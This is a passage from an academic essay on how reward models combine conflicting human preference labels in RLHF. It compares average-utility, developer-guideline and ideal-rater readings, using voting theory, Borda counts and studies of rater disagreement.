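Their results also show that a good average can hide losses. Compared with serving the four coffees equally often, Nash learning raised average satisfaction across the population but lowered it for several groups. The equal mix had a worst-group distortion of 1.12, better than Nash learning's 1.28. A method that used group membership to give people different mixes reduced worst-group distortion to 1.08.

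### Methods that aim at the average

Some researchers accept average utility as the target and change the training method to get closer to it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) first describes how the standard method departs from the average. When utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are a weighted average of the raters' own, in which raters who waver count for more than confident ones. A rater's influence on this average depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the rater's chance of choosing one response over the other. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.01 for someone who chooses the same response 99% of the time.

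Their sign estimator replaces the usual loss with one that counts only how often the reward ranks the rejected response higher. If some reward can match the majority on every pair, minimizing this loss finds one that does.

A majority of raters prefers the response with higher average utility if raters' deviations from the average are symmetric. This means that for every rater who likes certain responses more than average, another likes them less by the same amount. When two responses have equal average utility, these paired raters vote in opposite ways, so the vote splits evenly. If one response has even slightly higher average utility, it wins a majority. A rater's deviations can differ between responses and can be related to each other, so this assumption covers cases where the standard method remains biased.

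The sign estimator needs only ordinary anonymous comparisons, with one label per pair. Aouad and colleagues tested it on simulated people calibrated to real users, without imposing symmetry. The learned reward disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for the standard method. The angle between the learned and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, which is still a large error.

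Symmetry fails in the grant example, where a large group loses a little and a small group gains a lot. If customers always choose the response they prefer, the sign estimator matches the preference of the 80% and leaves the information out. Symmetry also fails in the voting example because one camp is larger than the other. The sign estimator would order the responses A, B, D, C in both populations from the table, so it would get the second population right and the first wrong, while the standard method gets only the first right.

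In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) collect more information instead of assuming symmetry. They also give a reason for choosing the average. A person's choices reveal their utilities only up to an added constant, and adding a constant to one group's utilities should not change which response is best. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' utilities has this property. Maximizing the utility of the worst-off group does not, because changing the constant can change which group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues see the average as the natural weighted sum, since any other would count some people more than others.

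They agree that anonymous comparisons can't identify this average. Their first remedy is to pair each comparison with another by the same user. The standard method treats the average of people's choice probabilities as the choice probability of an average person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes the resulting error as a variance term that reflects how widely preferences are spread. Two labels from one user give some information about that spread, which allows an approximate correction with very little extra data.

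The second remedy requires a label from every type of user on every pair, and it recovers the best policy exactly in the limit of unlimited data. The method uses only the pairs on which all types agree, but it still accounts for conflict, because how often the types agree on each response depends on how strong their preferences are. For any difference in utility $\Delta$, $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta) = e^{\Delta}$. Suppose two equally common types compare two responses, and the first response's utility is 1 lower than the second's for one type and 3 higher for the other. Both types choose the first response about 25.6% of the time and the second about 3.5% of the time. The ratio is $e^{2}$, and 2 is the sum of the two differences, so the average difference is 1.

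In this example the method discards 71% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss that trains the language model directly, without separate reward models, can use the discarded pairs and still recover the best policy. They conclude that a developer who wants to use all the data has to train individual reward models, which costs more. The method also relies on people wavering. If the two camps in the voting example never waver, they never agree about A and C, and the developer learns nothing about how strongly either camp feels.

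### What the labels measure

Even a perfect estimate of average utility would average only what the labels express. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that combining people's stated preferences may not track their combined welfare or values. They also criticize developers for treating a judgement about one norm, such as harmlessness, as a preference that takes everything into account.

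A rater's answer to a question is an elicited preference. It can differ from what the rater prefers for their own welfare, and both can differ from their all-things-considered preference, which includes their concern for other people and their views about what is right. A high-income customer asked which response is more helpful may choose the one without the grant information, because it is more helpful to them. The same customer may think a public admissions assistant should mention the grant, and may gladly accept a slightly longer answer so that a poorer student learns about it. If all the high-income customers feel this way, everyone wants the information included, even though 80% of the labels favor leaving it out.

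The three can also differ in the voting example. A rater who supports compulsory voting may choose the response that argues for it, yet believe that an assistant used by millions of people shouldn't take sides. Collecting more labels of the same kind would measure the rater's choice more precisely but wouldn't reveal that belief.

Anyone who defends the average reading therefore has to decide which preferences to average. Averaging people's preferences about their own welfare omits much of what they value, including fairness to others. All-things-considered preferences include these values, but averaging them can count some interests more than once. The low-income students' gain would count through their own preferences and again through those of every customer who sympathizes with them, so a group with fewer sympathizers would get less weight for the same need.

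Ordinary preference data doesn't settle this choice, because the labels mix different kinds of preference. One rater may choose what they would find useful, another what they think most users need, and a third whichever response fits the instructions. On the average reading, the Borda-like rule has some claim to serve people when raters answer from their own interests, the comparison pool resembles the model's output, and no minority has much more at stake than everyone else. Outside those conditions, premise 5 holds, because a high fitted reward is poor evidence that a response leaves people well satisfied on average.

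## Conformity to the developer's guidelines

On the guideline reading, a rater's label records how well a response meets the developer's guidelines, rather than the rater's own preference. Similarly, a driving examiner may mark a candidate down for resting a hand on the gearstick even if she drives that way herself. On this reading, Premise 2, which holds that labels express the raters' preferences, is false. The fitted reward would also not be at fault for matching no rater's preferences, because the developer never asked for them.

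### Judging a response as good of its kind

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the labels in RLHF are typically "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. Such a judgement is about how good something is by a particular criterion, such as how well a response follows the user's instructions, rather than how good it is overall or for the person judging. For example, a vegetarian can tell which of two steaks is better cooked without wanting either.

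If a rater prefers a response because it is less harmful, that preference comes from the standard of harmlessness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that labels are only data from which a machine learns an approximation of that standard. They therefore think developers are mistaken to describe RLHF as alignment with preferences, since developers already use it to align models with the norms of a role.

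When Anthropic collected its early harmlessness data, for example, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then chose the more harmful of two responses (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The raters presumably did not want harmful responses. To train a harmless assistant on these labels, a developer has to reward the response that the rater did not choose.

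The argument applies only where the developer names a criterion. Arena's visitors and PRISM's participants had no such criterion, so their labels are much closer to preferences.

Even when raters apply a criterion, it may not be the developer's. "Harmless" is an ordinary word, and a rater can apply it without knowing how a company defines it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves want models to meet standards that suit an assistant's role and that everyone affected has helped to negotiate. A company's written guidelines might fall well short of that. The guideline reading therefore also depends on the claim that raters apply the developer's standard rather than their own or the public's.

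### Raters as stand-ins for the designers

Coyne describes a role for raters that would make this claim true. In his "extension model", designers have views about how the system should respond but lack the time to judge every case, so raters extend those views by judging new cases as they think the designers would. If the designers decide that a label is wrong, they have no reason to keep it, because its only purpose was to record what they would have said.

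A developer following this model would choose raters who tend to reproduce its own judgements, ask them questions such as "Which best fits company policy?", and check their answers against labels the designers wrote. It could treat disagreement among raters as noise. It would have no reason to recruit a cross-section of the public, because it is not trying to measure the public's views.

Coyne's account suggests a practical test of whether a rater's label stands in for the developer's judgement: would the developer replace the label on learning that they disagreed with it? If the developer would keep it anyway, the rater's answer counts for something in its own right.

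The test is informative only when the developer and the rater both know the facts and still disagree about a label. A developer may keep a label because checking it would cost too much, which isn't deference to the rater. A developer may also replace a label because the rater missed a false statement, which anyone who wanted accurate labels would do.

### OpenAI's raters

InstructGPT is the best documented example of the extension model. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They explained that they wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

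The researchers' screening test served the same purpose. They applied a 75% cut-off to both flagging and rankings of responses. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, for which the researchers looked for an average mark of about 6 out of 7. In effect, the researchers overruled some raters before those raters supplied any labels.

OpenAI also changed the standard to suit its purpose. It told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks in the final evaluations. The evaluation instructions made an exception for a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. A rater could follow either set of instructions while disagreeing with it. If the labels had been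 meant to record what raters themselves cared about most, OpenAI would have had no grounds for reversing the priorities.

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. They suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. If so, the hedging came partly from a guideline rather than from the raters' own preference for cautious answers.

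The same documents also contain evidence against the guideline reading. Ouyang and colleagues list the researchers' preferences as only one of several influences, and they list the raters' preferences first. The evaluation instructions advised raters to settle borderline cases by asking which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant", which comes close to asking for a preference. OpenAI also asked raters to infer what the user had intended, which is a question about someone other than the rater.

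Coyne thinks that instructions of this kind produce a mixture of labels, because a rater told to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, a personal understanding of those words or the community's. All 19 of InstructGPT's raters who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. But two people can each find an instruction clear and understand it differently, and InstructGPT's raters disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons.

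The result of the override test is therefore mixed. OpenAI's answer was final when the instructions covered the case or a rater asked about it. Otherwise, the rater's answer usually stood by default, because most comparisons had only one rater and nobody would have noticed a disagreement.

### Anthropic's raters

Anthropic's 2022 team took nearly the opposite approach. According to Coyne, the team said it did not aim to "define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, so it mostly let raters interpret the words themselves. It hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. When raters and researchers disagreed, the team kept the rater's answer.

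Coyne classifies this as a case of raters supplying independent evidence. However, the team told the raters that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only responses that were both honest and helpful. The labels that favoured responses with broken web links went against these instructions. They stood because of the limits of the process, not because Anthropic accepted that a false link could be helpful.

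A defender of the guideline reading could explain the rest of the data with Coyne's observation that designers' preferences can refer to other people's. If Anthropic wanted an assistant that ordinary people would find helpful, then raters who relied on their own sense of "helpful" were doing what the company wanted. But the guideline would then amount to "use your own judgement", so it could not settle a disagreement between two raters who had both followed it, and the developer would again have to justify the rule that combines their answers.

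Narrower rules leave less room for this. Coyne discusses a 2022 DeepMind project in which raters judged whether a response had broken a specific rule, such as a ban on offering financial advice. He treats their answers as evidence about an objective matter. The answers also fit the guideline reading well, because DeepMind had chosen the rules. A rater who thinks assistants should offer financial advice would still have to record a violation when a response offered it.

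### Written principles and model graders

Developers now publish much longer statements of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They also use language models in place of human raters to compare responses. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model compares them by applying written principles.

Coyne points out that such principles are usually specific enough to express some of the designers' preferences, whereas a word like "harmlessness" expresses hardly any. The grading model's understanding of the words comes from its training text. The guideline reading fits this arrangement better than any account based on raters, because there are no raters whose preferences the labels could express. The guideline reading also passes the override test easily, since few people would say that a developer who disagrees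 with its grading model should defer to it.

But the problem of combining conflicting judgements remains when the raters are replaced. An early constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 drew on legal documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (Caputo, 2026, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*). According to the company's explanation, quoted by Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, the model applied only one of the constitution's principles each time it judged which of two responses was better during training.

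The choice of principle is then a hidden context. Suppose a user has a headache, and one response recommends an aspirin while the other recommends seeing a doctor. A principle about being helpful favours the aspirin, and a principle about referring people to experts favours the doctor. If training draws the two principles equally often, the labels split evenly, even though the grader applies each principle consistently. If the list contains three principles that favour the aspirin for every one that favours the doctor, the aspirin gets 75% of the labels and its reward is about 1.10 higher. The number of similar principles therefore acts as a voting weight, perhaps without anyone having decided that helpfulness matters three times as much.

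A published document supports reading alignment as conformity to the developer's guidelines only to the extent that the document governs the labels. It must also specify which principle gives way when two conflict, or the training procedure will determine that by accident.

### Cases that the guidelines leave open

Lawyers have long known that written rules do not decide every case. Caputo draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who gave two reasons. People who write rules don't know all the facts that will arise, and they haven't fully decided what they want in situations they did not foresee. When rules and precedents don't settle a case, a court has to balance competing interests. A rater with a page of guidelines is often in a similar position.

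Buyl and colleagues call this latitude "alignment discretion" and propose ways to measure it. They start with a list of principles and ask, for each pair of responses, which response better satisfies each principle. There are three possible outcomes:

- In a consensus, at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other.
- In a conflict, different principles favour different responses.
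- In a case of indifference, no principle favours either response.

Only a consensus leaves the rater nothing to decide. Buyl and colleagues describe a label that goes against a consensus as arbitrary, and define a rater's arbitrariness as

$$\mathrm{DA} = \Pr\big(\text{label opposes the consensus} \mid \text{the principles reach a consensus}\big)$$

counting only the pairs on which the rater states a preference. From the conflicts, they calculate how often the rater sides with one principle over another, and then give each principle $c$ a weight $w_c$ such that $\sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$ predicts how often $c$ wins against $c'$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of responses.

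They applied these measures to Anthropic's harmlessness data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The 21 principles came from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered principles from the public. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which response better satisfied each principle.

The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. When they had a consensus, the labels contradicted it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time for the overall preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF. Three reward models trained on Anthropic's data contradicted the consensus less often than the raters had, in 21.0% to 22.9% of cases, perhaps because fitting a model averages out some individual errors.

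These figures show that a sensible list of principles is a poor summary of what Anthropic's raters were doing, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat their labels as applications of guidelines that Anthropic might have written down. They do not show that raters disobeyed instructions, because the raters had never seen the 21 principles. Buyl and colleagues selected these principles because neither dataset came with a complete list of its own. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. Its own arbitrariness was below 1% on both datasets, but this is unsurprising because it was being compared with its own verdicts.

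The conflicts are less damaging to the guideline reading than they appear. A rater who asks how the designers would balance helpfulness against harm is still extending the designers' judgement, much as a judge who weighs one legal principle against another is still trying to apply the law. Choices are harder to explain when nothing in the guidelines favours either response and the rater has to pick one, because personal taste is then as likely an explanation as any.

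Longer guidelines would not necessarily help. Buyl and colleagues point out that making principles more specific can reduce conflict but tends to leave more pairs to which no principle applies. Adding principles covers more pairs but creates more opportunities for conflict. They also found that reward models could closely reproduce how raters ranked the principles, but RLHF did not reliably pass that ranking on to the language model. The raters' discretion may therefore shape the fitted reward more than it shapes the finished assistant.

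### Voting on what the guidelines mean

Raters can also misread a guideline that does cover the case. The fitted reward then combines their readings in the same Borda-like way it would combine their preferences.

Suppose a developer wants the assistant to decline to discuss contested political questions, but tells raters only that it should not take sides on them. For the question about compulsory voting, the comparison pool contains equal numbers of refusals (D), balanced summaries (B) and arguments for one side (A). Sixty percent of the raters understand the instruction as intended and rank the responses D, B, A from best to worst. The other 40% assume that the developer would never want a user to leave without an answer, so they rank them B, A, D.

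The refusal has a Borda score of 0.6, because 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. The summary scores 0.7, because 40% prefer it to the refusal and everyone prefers it to the argument. The fitted order is therefore summary, refusal, argument. Neither group reported this order, and the developer did not want it, even though most raters understood the instruction correctly.

The summary cannot be defended here as a reasonable compromise, as it might be on the group reading, because the developer had one policy in mind and 40% of the raters got it wrong. For the extension model, Coyne advises treating such disagreement as noise and reducing it to a single answer for each pair. Taking a majority vote first would produce the order D, B, A, but this requires several raters per pair and fails if most of them misread the instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a serious example of the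 majority being wrong. If most raters do not notice certain forms of discrimination, a model trained on their pooled judgements of harm will probably cause that kind of harm.

On this reading, unlike the others, the developer can resolve a disagreement between raters by looking at the disputed pair and saying which response it wanted. If it never does so, it is relying on a voting rule to determine what its own policy means.

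### Two instructions for the voting question

In the original voting example, 60% of raters privately rank the four responses A, B, D, C, and 40% rank them C, B, D, A. Response C argues for the other side. The same raters would label the responses differently under different instructions.

The first instruction is to choose the response that informs the user without taking a side, and to put neutrality ahead of informing. All raters then rank the summary first and the refusal second. The second instruction is to choose the response that best gives the user the frank opinion they asked for. All raters then rank both arguments above the summary, and the summary above the refusal. Neither instruction helps raters choose between A and C, so they decide that comparison by their own politics. The table shows the Borda scores when the four responses are equally common in the pool.

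| Response | Raters' own preferences | Inform without taking a side | Give a frank opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.867 |
| B | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.800 |
| D | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.000 |

The balanced summary ranks first under one set of instructions and third under the other, although the raters' political views have not changed. An observer who took the labels for preferences would conclude that the raters like balanced summaries much more in the first case than in the second.

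The raters' politics hardly matter under the first instruction, because A and C both rank well below the summary and the refusal. Under the second, their politics determine which side the assistant takes. The fitted reward for A is about 0.41 higher than for C, so training with a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of A against C by about 58. The company asked for frankness, but the resulting assistant argues for the political majority among its raters. The override test is inconclusive for this pair, because the developer had no view for the raters to extend.

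The developer could prevent this by allowing ties. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's raters to mark outputs of similar quality as tied, and it left ties out of the reward model's training data. If raters marked A and C as tied, the two arguments would have equal rewards, since each beats the summary and the refusal every time. Any lean toward either side in the finished model would then have to come from elsewhere, such as the text the developer first trained it on.

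### What an accurate label would claim

If the guideline reading is right, training on the fitted reward makes a model conform to a company's policy, as the raters understood it. This is a respectable aim, and few people would object to it for matters such as tone or format. But it is different from alignment with human preferences. OpenAI warned on its InstructGPT page that the influences on its data "do not guarantee our models are aligned to the preferences of any broader group".

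Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) give a less careful description in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, where they introduce RLHF as an attempt to minimize the divergence between "true human preferences" and a learned model of them. If raters were applying a developer's rules, the learned model could match their labels perfectly and still be weak evidence of what they or anyone else truly preferred.

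Users' preferences enter through the policy, but only as far as the policy allows. OpenAI's instructions defined a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps them with their task, so a model that conforms to the policy will often give users what they want. A defender of the label could point to this, and it may explain why people like the results. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters were not the users and could be mistaken about what the users intended. The company also decides how far a user's wishes should yield to its other aims, as it did when it put helpfulness first for training and second for evaluation.

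The guideline reading therefore cannot justify the term "preference alignment". If the developer's instructions make it clear which response is better, premise 2 is false, and the model is aligned with the instructions. If they don't, as in the choice between the two arguments about compulsory voting, raters have to rely mostly on their own preferences, and the original argument still applies to those raters' labels.

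## The judgement of an idealized reasonable rater

If two radiologists disagree about whether an X-ray shows a broken wrist, at least one of them is wrong. A hospital that consults ten radiologists wants to know whether the wrist is broken. On the ideal-rater reading, developers consult raters for a similar reason. They want to know which response an informed, impartial and reasonable rater would judge best, and each label is fallible evidence of that judgement.

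On this reading, premise 3 is false, because raters who disagree are making mistakes about a shared question. Premise 2 is also weaker, because a label records what a rater believes about a response, which may differ from what the rater wants. A fitted reward that matches no rater's ranking would then not be a problem, just as the average of ten imperfect measurements of a table's length may be the best estimate even if it matches none of them.

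### Who the ideal rater is

Philosophers and lawyers both use imaginary judges as standards. Roderick Firth proposed in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) that calling an act right means saying that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how an act affects each person, has no personal stake or attachment, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Richard Brandt later suggested a less idealized judge, who is impartial, in a normal state of mind, and aware of the facts that bear on the case.

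The law's reasonable person knows far less than Firth's observer but is more careful than many real people. In the English case of *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned down. The farmer argued that he had acted on his own best judgement, but the court held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence.

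An ideal rater would fall somewhere between the two. They would understand the prompt, check the claims in each response, consider everyone the answer affects, and have no stake in the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention ideal observer theories among the proposals for what AI systems should be aligned with, but object that it is far from clear how to put such an abstract standard into practice. Since no ideal observer is available, developers have to rely on the judgements of ordinary raters.

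### Labels as evidence

Coyne calls this use of raters the "evidence model". A rater's judgement gives the developer a reason to believe, for example, that a response is harmful, and therefore a reason to train the model differently. On the guideline reading, a developer who disagrees with a label can replace it, but on the evidence model that would be irrational unless the developer had better evidence, much as it would be irrational to ignore a radiologist because the diagnosis is unwelcome.

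Raters can supply evidence about facts or about a community's standards. If 60 of 100 raters say that a drug is toxic at a given dose, some of them are wrong, because the drug is either toxic at that dose or not. If 60 of 100 people drawn from a community find a song lyric offensive, the community is divided, but nobody need be mistaken. Coyne therefore recommends that developers who want facts choose raters for their expertise. These developers may check how well the raters agree and can reduce the answers to a single verdict. For community standards, Coyne recommends sampling the community and keeping the percentage, because the developer is trying to measure the division of opinion.

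The ideal-rater reading works only if ratings are evidence about facts, or about something enough like a fact to have a correct answer. Evidence about a community's standards does not show that raters who disagree are mistaken, so it does not affect premise 3.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

*Optimal Voting Rules* (Young, 1995) contrasts two views of voting. Modern theorists mostly treat votes as expressions of differing preferences and values. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet treated them as information. He held that voters disagree because they make errors of judgement, and would otherwise all agree on the best choice.

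Condorcet's jury theorem explains why pooling can help. It assumes that:

- voters choose between two options, of which exactly one is correct
- each voter is right with the same probability $p$, which is greater than one half
- one voter's errors are independent of another's, given which option is correct.

The chance that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as the number of voters (taken to be odd, to avoid ties) grows. For $n$ voters it is

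$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The table gives the results for raters who are slightly better and slightly worse than a coin toss.

| Number of raters | Majority correct if each is right 55% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Pooling therefore amplifies whatever tendency the raters have. The pooled judgement of a hundred mediocre judges can be more accurate than that of one good judge, but if each is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the pooled judgement will probably be wrong too.

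Because most pairs have only one label, the reward model has to pool judgements across similar prompts. The theorem's reasoning still applies if raters' judgements on those prompts are independent and more often right than wrong. For example, a rater who occasionally clicks the wrong button does little damage to a large dataset.

### When the Borda winner is most likely to be best

Raters usually have more than two responses to consider, and the fitted reward combines their choices roughly as a Borda count would. This could be an advantage on the ideal-rater reading. Young (1988) showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that, contrary to Condorcet's view, an option that beats every other by majority vote is not always the most likely to be best, and that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate. This is the strongest defence of a Borda-like reward, because it justifies the rule as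 a way to estimate which response is best rather than as a compromise between raters.

The simplest version comes from an earlier paper by Young, which Pivato (2011) restates in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*. Suppose one response is best and the others are equally good. Each rater independently prefers the best response to any given rival with probability $p > 1/2$, and chooses between the other responses by tossing a coin. Let $N(y,z)$ be the number of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$. If every rater judges every pair, then

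$$P(\text{labels} \mid y \text{ is best}) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\sum_z N(y,z)}$$

The exponent is the Borda count of $y$, so the response with the highest Borda count makes the labels most probable. This holds for any number of raters and any $p$ above one half.

A question about medication fits these assumptions fairly well, and Coyne gives dosage as an example of a clear factual matter on which developers should treat labels as evidence. Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. One response gives the correct dose, and three others are unhelpful in different ways. Pharmacists, judging independently, prefer the correct response to each of the others 80% of the time and split evenly between any two unhelpful ones. The correct response has a Borda score of 0.8, and each of the others has 0.4. The fitted reward puts the correct response about 1.39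 above the other three and predicts the split on every pair exactly. Removing one of the unhelpful responses from the comparison pool doesn't change the correct response's Borda score or its lead in fitted reward, because it does equally well against each of them.

In the voting example, by contrast, everyone ranks the summary (B) second, while 60% rank A first and 40% rank C first. If the summary is the best response, then even with the value of $p$ that best fits these rankings, Young's model predicts that about 42% of raters would rank it first and 12% would rank it last, but no rater does either. The Borda count still picks the summary when the four responses are equally common in the pool, but the model that would make the summary the most likely best answer is plainly false.

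### What if the responses have a full order?

Often one response is best, another is decent and a third is terrible. Condorcet's own model allows for this. It assumes that the responses have a correct ranking and that each rater judges each pair correctly with probability $p$, independently of every other judgement. If all rankings are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a ranking $R$ given the labels is proportional to $e^{kA(R)}$, where $A(R)$ is the number of individual judgements that agree with $R$, and $k = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

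To find the chance that $y$ is best, we add up these terms over every ranking that has $y$ first. When raters are barely better than chance, $k$ is close to zero and $e^{kA(R)}$ is approximately $1 + kA(R)$. Every ranking with $y$ first agrees with all the judgements in favour of $y$. A judgement about two other responses agrees with exactly half of those rankings, so such judgements contribute the same total whichever response $y$ is. The sum therefore depends on $y$ only through its Borda count, and the Borda winner is the response most likely to be best.

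The condition that $k$ be small is very strict. With ten raters in the voting example, six in one camp and four in the other, the summary is most likely to be the best response only if raters judge pairs correctly less than about 54.8% of the time. With 100 raters split in the same proportions, the limit falls to about 50.5%. Above these limits, A, the Condorcet winner, is most likely to be the best response. All 100 raters also agree that the summary is better than the refusal, which would almost never happen if they were that close to guessing.

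Young's result therefore supports the Borda count when one response stands out from a group of equals, or when raters' judgements carry very little information. It doesn't support the Borda count as a general method for finding the best response when large groups hold firm, opposing views.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, start with familiar voting rules and ask whether any model of voters' errors would make each rule the best estimate of the correct outcome. If votes are independent, the Borda count passes this test. In their model for four candidates, a voter is twice as likely to put the best candidate in any given place as in the place below it, so 53% of voters rank it first and 7% rank it last. But every other rule that awards points by position also passes, including one that counts only first places, so passing doesn't show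 that the Borda count is the right rule to use.

The Copeland rule fails the test. Conitzer and Sandholm found two sets of votes that each give the same Copeland winner, but a different winner when combined. No method of weighing independent evidence can do this, because if each set of evidence best supports the same candidate, the combined evidence must too. Developers who take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward therefore give up this defence.

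If votes need not be independent, every voting rule gives the best estimate of the correct answer under some error model, such as one in which voters never cast a set of votes that leads the rule to a wrong answer. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore leave open whether their own error models are reasonable. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a voting rule maximizes voters' total utility, for some way of assigning utilities, if and only if it is the best estimate of a correct answer under some error model. The same formula can thus fit both the average reading and the ideal-rater reading, and we can't choose between them without knowing why the raters disagreed.

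### Biases that raters share

It is hard to ensure that raters err independently. Anthropic's raters, for example, often made the same mistake of rewarding broken web links. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that majority voting also treats each rater's judgements of different items as independent, although the rater's biases often connect them. This matters more when a few people supply many labels. InstructGPT's raters covered more than 800 prompts each on average, so one person's habits could affect the labels for hundreds of prompts.

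The theorem's two conditions on voters, independence and competence, also conflict. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a "fundamental tension" between them, and Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies both at once. For one particular prompt, raters' errors may be independent, but we can't assume that most people get that prompt right. Across prompts in general, we may have reason to trust raters' average accuracy, but their errors will be linked because the same prompts mislead many of them.

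Suppose 40% of prompts are easy and 60% are misleading, and raters are right 85% of the time on the easy ones and 35% of the time on the misleading ones. A single rater is then right 55% of the time. A majority of 101 raters is right only about 40% of the time, because it is almost always right about the easy prompts and almost always wrong about the misleading ones. Pooling makes the judgement worse here, even though the average rater is right more than half the time.

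A defender can reply that developers can look for misleading prompts, and that better instructions, fact-checking tools or more time would make raters more accurate on them. This is a good reply for links and dosages, where someone can check the answer without consulting the raters. It is less helpful for questions like whether a joke demeans someone, because the developer has no separate answer to check the ratings against.

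### When a minority knows better

Raters who overlook discrimination, as in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example, have competence below one half. If most raters don't recognize an antisemitic trope, collecting more labels makes the wrong verdict more certain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest selecting raters whom the potential harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about its effects. Coyne draws a similar lesson from standpoint epistemology, the view that a person's social position can give them knowledge that outsiders lack. A developer needs a wide variety of raters to detect many kinds of harm, but a pool that mirrors the population may contain too few people from a small group to affect the result.

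In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a system to find such cases in potentially offensive text. They used a dataset in which five raters scored each text from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive), along with information about each rater's background and experience of online content. One model predicted the score a particular rater would give. Another predicted which group the text targeted, so the system could estimate how members of that group would score it. The baseline used only the text and predicted the average score.

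| Quantity predicted | Baseline error | Error with rater information |
|---|---|---|
| An individual rater's score | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Variance among a text's raters | 1.16 | 0.78 |
| Average score from the targeted group | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The reductions are 22%, 33% and 22%. If raters differed only through random error, knowing who they were wouldn't have helped predict their scores. Some of the gain may come from groups using the scale differently, but the result is good evidence against treating raters as interchangeable. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) similarly reports that, on several subjective labelling tasks, models that grouped raters by how often they agreed outperformed models trained on the majority's label.

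Neither result shows that the minority is right. Fleisig and colleagues measured how well they could predict the targeted group's scores. They argue separately that the group is usually well placed to recognize harm, because of its experience and because it bears the consequences. They also warn against treating a group as if it had one opinion. In a check of 100 texts, their system listed exactly the right targets for 58. All the raters lived in the United States or Canada, so the findings may not apply where people face other kinds of persecution.

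The ideal-rater reading can accommodate better-informed minorities, because if raters' labels are evidence, a developer should give more weight to raters who know more. Suppose four of the five raters for a text are right 55% of the time and the fifth, who belongs to the targeted group, is right 80% of the time. A simple majority is right about 68% of the time, so the developer would do better to listen to the fifth rater alone. But the ordinary fitted reward counts all five labels equally, so weighting raters by knowledge is a different method of training. It also requires the developer to decide who is well informed, and there is no qualification for judging whether a joke is demeaning that is comparable to a pharmacist's examinations.

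### More than one ideal rater

The objections so far apply even if all ideal raters would reach the same verdict. Brandt doubted that ideal observers would always agree. He studied the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona and reported that they tolerated rough treatment of animals that he found wrong, though they held the same beliefs as he did about how much the animals suffered. If people can agree on the facts and still react differently, two fully informed and impartial observers might too.

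In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls listed reasons why reasonable people disagree, which he called the "burdens of judgement". Evidence can be complex and conflicting. People can agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently. Moral and political concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's life experience affects how they interpret them. None of these reasons involves prejudice, ignorance or carelessness, so idealized raters without those faults would still disagree for these reasons.

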